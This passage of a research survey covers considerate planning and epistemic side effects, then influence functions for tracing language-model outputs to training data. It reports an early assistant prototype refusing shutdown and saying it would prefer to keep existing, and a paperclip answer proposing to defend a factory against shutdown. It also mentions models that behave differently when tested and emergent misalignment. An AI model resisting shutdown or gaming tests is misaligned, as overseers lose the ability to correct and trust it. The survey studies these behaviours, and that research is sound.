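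To find such plans, the authors add a bookkeeping stage after the truck reaches its goal. For each animal's goal, the planner must either show that the animal can still reach it or incur a penalty. An ordinary cost-minimising planner then finds the plan that blocks the fewest goals. If the penalties also reflect how likely each goal is, the plan maximises the chance that the next agent can still reach its goal.

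In tests on 12 problems, ordinary planning blocked at least one goal in five. Planning to preserve goals blocked fewer goals in all five, and none in four of them. Minimising change was a poor substitute. In the truck problem it cut the number of altered facts from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three animal goals, and in another problem it blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left open. Preserving goals took longer, with the truck problem taking 38 seconds instead of about half a second with ordinary planning.

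Klassen and colleagues consider only what others can do immediately after the plan ends, not longer chains of goals. Their method also needs a model that includes the relevant facts, a limit it shares with reward machines.

### Side effects on what people believe

A robot can also harm people by changing what they know or believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines these effects as changes to knowledge or beliefs that the objective did not specify. A robot that moves the plates while you are out leaves you with a false belief about where they are. A robot can also leave people ignorant of something or give them a true belief that leads to harm. For example, an assistant might correctly tell someone that a shopping mall is open during a pandemic, and they might go there and catch the disease.

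The method from *Be Considerate* needs one change to cover such cases. A person who cannot see everything acts on what they have observed, so the value for that person depends on both the actual state and their history of observations. The robot uses this value in F.

The authors tested the change in another kitchen, where the human could not see into closed cupboards or watch the robot. The robot gave the human's reward about four times the weight of its own. The table shows how much reward the human lost under each method:

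| Situation | No extra term | Robot assumes the human sees everything | Robot allows for limited sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Expired food in a cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first three situations, the robot that accounted for the human's limited sight gave up four extra points of its own reward to put everything back where the human expected it. In the clearest case, the wet floor, a robot that assumes the human can see the water has no reason to protect the sign, so it knocks the sign over and the human slips. In the last situation, a cupboard left open reveals food that the human does not know has expired.

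Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand, so the robot did not have to work out what anyone believed. Its reward also falls only when a false belief makes a human do worse by their own reward function, so it could freely mislead people who did no worse as a result. This matters if deception is bad in itself. Klassen and colleagues therefore name an explicit model of beliefs as the first challenge for later work. Klassen lists a related paper from the same year, *Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, on planners that treat what agents know or believe as something to aim for.

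### Many people's values, and theory of mind

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as a contribution to pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems fit the values of many different people. The paper mostly restates the 2022 paper and reports no new experiments, but it suggests two more ways to combine people's interests. One is to let the members of a group vote on a collective value function. The other, the generalised Gini rule, gives more weight to people who are worse off. In the earlier example of A and B, this rule favours X when the worse-off person has less than 80% of the weight and Y when they have more, so it offers a range of positions between the expected value and the worst case.

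A companion workshop paper, *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, connects the idea to the group's work on fairness. As Klassen summarises it, an AI system could reflect different stakeholders' values at different times.

McIlraith's AI2050 project deals more directly with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to oneself and others. Schmidt Sciences' *Sheila McIlraith* describes the aim as a "purposeful" theory of mind, in which an AI system would also use that understanding to weigh how its actions affect other people's welfare and agency. The 28 fellows of 2025, seven of them senior, are eligible for more than $18 million in total, according to the University of Toronto's *Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Sheila McIlraith awarded AI2050 fellowships* (2025). Both announcements describe aims but give no results. The project would have to supply an account of what the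 next person wants and believes, which the kitchen experiments took as given.

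## How influence functions trace a model's output to its training data

The influence function, Grosse's main tool for training data attribution, estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to check whether a few data points had an outsized effect on an analysis. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017.

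### From one example to one output

Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N examples. Suppose that one example, z, gets a little extra weight ε. Training now minimises

J(θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z alone. The slope of this sum is zero at its minimum, so the slope of J has to cancel ε times the gradient of L. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of J, and it gives the rate at which the slope of J changes as the parameters move. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H therefore shows how far the minimum moves:

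change in θ* per unit of ε = −H⁻¹ × gradient of L(z, θ*)

Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/N.

For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is the θ that minimises the average squared error. At 4, the squared error for the number 10 has a gradient of −12, and the second derivative of the average is 2, so the minimum moves by 12/2 = 6 per unit of ε. Deleting the 10 sets ε to −1/4, so the predicted shift is −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate falls short because deleting the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, but the formula still uses all of it. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would fall short by only 0.1%.

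The last step is to convert the estimated change in the parameters into a change in the output. In the earlier walking-time program, the formula estimates that deleting the mistaken entry lowers θ by 2.5 minutes per kilometre, when the true decrease is 3. The predicted time for a 3 km walk changes by three times as much as θ, so the estimated effect is −7.5 minutes and the true effect is −9. For a language model, the output is usually the log-probability of a particular response to a prompt. Researchers can multiply the gradient of that output by H⁻¹ once and then compare the result with the gradient of each training example, which takes far less computation than retraining the model for every example.

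### What the estimate matches in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Neural networks usually have many minima, and developers often stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. By 2020 other researchers had found that influence estimates for neural networks often failed to predict the effect of retraining, and called them fragile.

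Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. First, retraining from scratch can end in a different minimum, while the estimate covers only the neighbourhood of the finished model. Second, the estimate includes damping, a small number added to the curvature so that the inverse exists, which keeps the parameters near their old values. Third, if the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even if no data is removed. The other two parts are the straight-line approximation and errors in computing the inverse Hessian, a step that Wang and colleagues later worked to improve. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch in all the neural networks studied.

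Bae and colleagues then defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the finished parameters θˢ and finds the θ that minimises

average D(new prediction, old prediction) − ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

D measures how far a prediction has moved from its old value. For squared error, it is the squared difference between the two. The first term keeps predictions on the training data where they were, the second makes the model worse on the deleted example, and the third keeps the parameters close to their old values, with λ as the damping. So the PBRF describes a trained model that unlearns one example and otherwise changes as little as possible.

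They trained five networks to recognise handwritten digits and deleted one random example at a time, 20 times in all. The table shows how well the influence estimates correlated with the actual change in test loss, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
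| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The agreement on ranking was sometimes weaker, at 0.52 for LeNet, but the calculation clearly approximates a well-defined quantity. That quantity may not be what a safety researcher wants to know, since asking which data caused an output is more naturally a question about retraining.

### Reaching 52 billion parameters

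A year later, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Grosse explained in a talk that December that he did this work with two of his students as a visiting researcher at Anthropic (Grosse (2023), in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*). His SRI chair began later, in 2024.

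The full Hessian of the largest model would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The team approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC, which James Martens and Grosse published in 2015 to speed up training, approximates these entries by multiplying numbers from two tables of a million entries each. One table records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The method ignores interactions between layers and assumes that the inputs and gradients within a layer are independent.

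EK-FAC, a 2018 refinement by other researchers, keeps the main directions found from the two tables but measures the curvature along each direction separately. This takes another million numbers, so about three million replace a trillion. Multiplying by the inverse then mostly means dividing by the curvature plus damping along each direction. In tests on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as the standard iterative method, and it was orders of magnitude faster when there were several outputs to explain. Grosse said the team had at first considered EK-FAC a naive baseline.

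The search was the other bottleneck. Computing a gradient for every training sequence takes as much computation as the original training, and a simple search would repeat this for each query (a response to explain). The team first used a keyword-matching score to select 10,000 candidates per query. This took little computation, but it favoured text that shared words with the query and could hide more abstract connections. They therefore compressed the query gradients enough to hold dozens in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them at once. They used the keyword results to judge how much unfiltered text to search, and scanned at least 10 million sequences. That was only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some more influential passages.

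### What the 2023 study found

In one query, an early prototype of Claude refused to consent to being shut down, saying it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the influential passages only shared words with the response, such as one about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had "grown accustomed to existing" without a bishop. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top results included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal asks why its crew must leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues found the same shift towards abstract connections in mathematics and programming.

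In larger models, training text in one language also had more influence on output in another. The researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, then measured the influence on the translations of the ten English passages that had mattered most for the original. These passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but in the largest they mattered as much for the translations as for the English version.

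The assistant's role-play appeared to come from imitating its training data. When asked how a superintelligent agent would make paperclips, the assistant proposed defending its factory against attempts to shut it down. Many of the passages ranked most influential for the largest model discussed the risks of superintelligent AI, and a large fraction described the well-known thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips regardless of the harm it causes. However, no single passage accounted for a response. For the eight queries whose influence distributions the paper plots, no passage would have raised the probability of the whole response by a factor of more than about 2.7.

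Most surprisingly, a training sentence's influence depended on its word order. The team tested this with an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a training sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the office came before the name. Putting the name first lowered the influence, and deleting everything but the name then made no further difference, so the model was apparently learning nothing from the reversed sentence about how the name and the office were related. Other researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts in one order and found that it did no better than chance when tested in the other, a failure now known as the reversal curse. This is good evidence for the method, because the influence estimates pointed to the effect before anyone had tested it by training.

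Grosse and colleagues studied models after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and all the models were smaller than the one behind the assistant. Their results can suggest where a response came from, but not why later fine-tuning made the assistant choose it. The researchers also considered only the parameters in one type of layer, and they left open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

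### Criticism and later tests

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues at Singapore Management University concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two models with seven billion parameters on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, then checked whether the example ranked as most influential for a harmful response was itself harmful. With 20 examples of each kind, three influence methods were right 82.5% to 95% of the time. With 20 harmful examples among 250, they were right 0.1% to 21.2% of the time, compared with 8% for a random choice. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, was right at least 96% of the time.

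Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, and they assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones without deleting them one by one to check. That assumption is reasonable for the group as a whole. One of the models complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful data. One method attributed instructions on insider trading to training data about recycling paper, and a method that makes such errors is not much use for cleaning a dataset.

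Two studies from late 2026 checked attributions by training models with and without particular data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed sentences with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and confirmed that a model trained without them did worse. They then tested whether influence functions picked out those sentences for a model trained on all the data. Their models were the size of GPT-2 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

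For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences had the property. The figure was at most 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which keyword search found every time. For facts, the influence methods reached at most 35% on one collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia. These figures understate how often the methods found useful evidence, because many of the apparent misses were relevant in another way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". K-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods, and the one that ignored curvature was the weakest. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much chance affected the results.

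Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for this less obvious evidence and tested whether it mattered. They used EK-FAC to rank Wikipedia sentences by influence for 15 grammatical phenomena and set aside those that directly contained the phenomenon. They then deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained from scratch. They compared the results with those from deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The test involved training 270 models of 67 million parameters each.

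Deleting the influential sentences reduced accuracy more for every phenomenon and from each of five starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The loss was mostly confined to the phenomenon in question, with a median of 11.4 points there and 0.3 on the others. Some of the largest losses came on phenomena that the models had barely learned, so they may partly reflect fragile patterns instead of grammar.

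This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible passages, and it goes against the broadest reading of the 2024 criticism. But the study tested large groups of sentences in small models. It does not show that the top-ranked example caused a particular response, or that the scores predict the size of an effect. Neither 2026 study repeats the fine-tuning test in which the influence methods failed.

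### Training that stops early or comes in stages

An ordinary influence function uses only the finished model, so it ignores how long training lasted and when an example appeared. Unrolling accounts for both by following an example's effect through every later update. But exact unrolling has to store the model's parameters at each step, and in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of no case where it had been used on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

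Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. In their experiments it needed only six saved copies of the model. Along a direction with curvature σ, an ordinary influence function without damping multiplies an example's gradient by 1/σ. For a segment of K steps at learning rate η, SOURCE multiplies it by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

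Suppose η is 0.1 and K is 100. In a steep direction, where σ is 1, both methods give about 1. In a flat direction, where σ is 0.01, the influence function gives 100 and SOURCE gives about 9.5, because 100 small steps are not enough to reach the minimum.

The same approach can separate pretraining from fine-tuning. During a later segment of the same length, an earlier effect shrinks by a factor of e^(−ηKσ). It almost disappears in the steep direction, while about 90% survives in the flat one. Bae and colleagues reported that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, especially for unfinished or multi-stage training. Their largest model had 120 million parameters. The basic version of SOURCE multiplies the computation needed for an EK-FAC influence function by the number of saved copies.

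Details of training can still cause errors. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a related unrolling method that assumes plain gradient descent, although most modern models use the AdamW optimiser. In one test on GPT-2, correcting the formula raised the rank correlation between the method's predictions and the results of retraining from 0.43 to 0.83. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlation after correction ranged from 0.28 to 0.67 and was highest at the lowest learning rate. SOURCE can allow for the choice of optimiser, but Deng and colleagues did not test it directly.

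### Training that gives a different model each time

Even a perfect estimate can look wrong if randomness in training changes the model more than deleting the example does. Suppose an output varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1, and deleting an example shifts its average by 0.1. Making that shift twice its standard error would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

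In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid, Grosse and colleagues try to predict how deleting a training example changes the whole range of models that training might produce. In one small regression problem, deleting the example with the largest effect on the distribution of predictions barely moved their average but made them much more variable. A search based on averages would miss such an example, which could matter if the example makes a harmful behaviour appear in some training runs and not others.

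The paper also helps explain why influence functions work even when their assumptions fail. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the result of unrolling approaches the influence function as training continues, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof does not require the loss to have a single minimum. In a test on a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolling and influence functions reached about 90%, and the flat component hardly affected the predictions. The experiments were small. The theorem describes long training with a shrinking learning rate, so SOURCE is still needed when training stops early.

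### Uses in safety

Grosse now wants researchers he supervises through MATS, a mentoring programme, to apply these methods to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. He also wants them to study out-of-context reasoning, where a model uses facts from training that do not appear in the prompt. To investigate emergent misalignment, a researcher could take a harmful response, rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on it, and retrain the model without the top group to see if the behaviour goes away. Retraining would check the ranking, which is important because some influence methods did badly at finding harmful examples in 2024.

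Attribution tools are becoming easier to get. *Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source library that runs many attribution methods on models with billions of parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues used this library for their tests. The paper also includes a case study on finding the individual tokens that teach a model hazardous biological knowledge, so that developers can remove or rewrite them.

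Outputs are harder to trace in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own examples during training. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), attribution methods found the relevant training steps at 4.1 to 4.9 times the rate expected by chance. But a control that used only the size of the updates, regardless of the behaviour under study, did about as well. The methods had found steps at which the model learned something, without identifying which attempts taught it the behaviour.

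Grosse's AI2050 project goes beyond tracing a known behaviour. Schmidt Sciences describes two problems that developers would need to solve to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One is determining which of a model's properties changed after a stage of training. Influence functions start from a chosen output, so they cannot by themselves reveal a change that nobody thought to look for.

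The other problem is to find rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or to put an upper limit on their probability. Ordinary testing gives only a weak limit. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could fail even more often. Schmidt Sciences' description includes these aims but no results.
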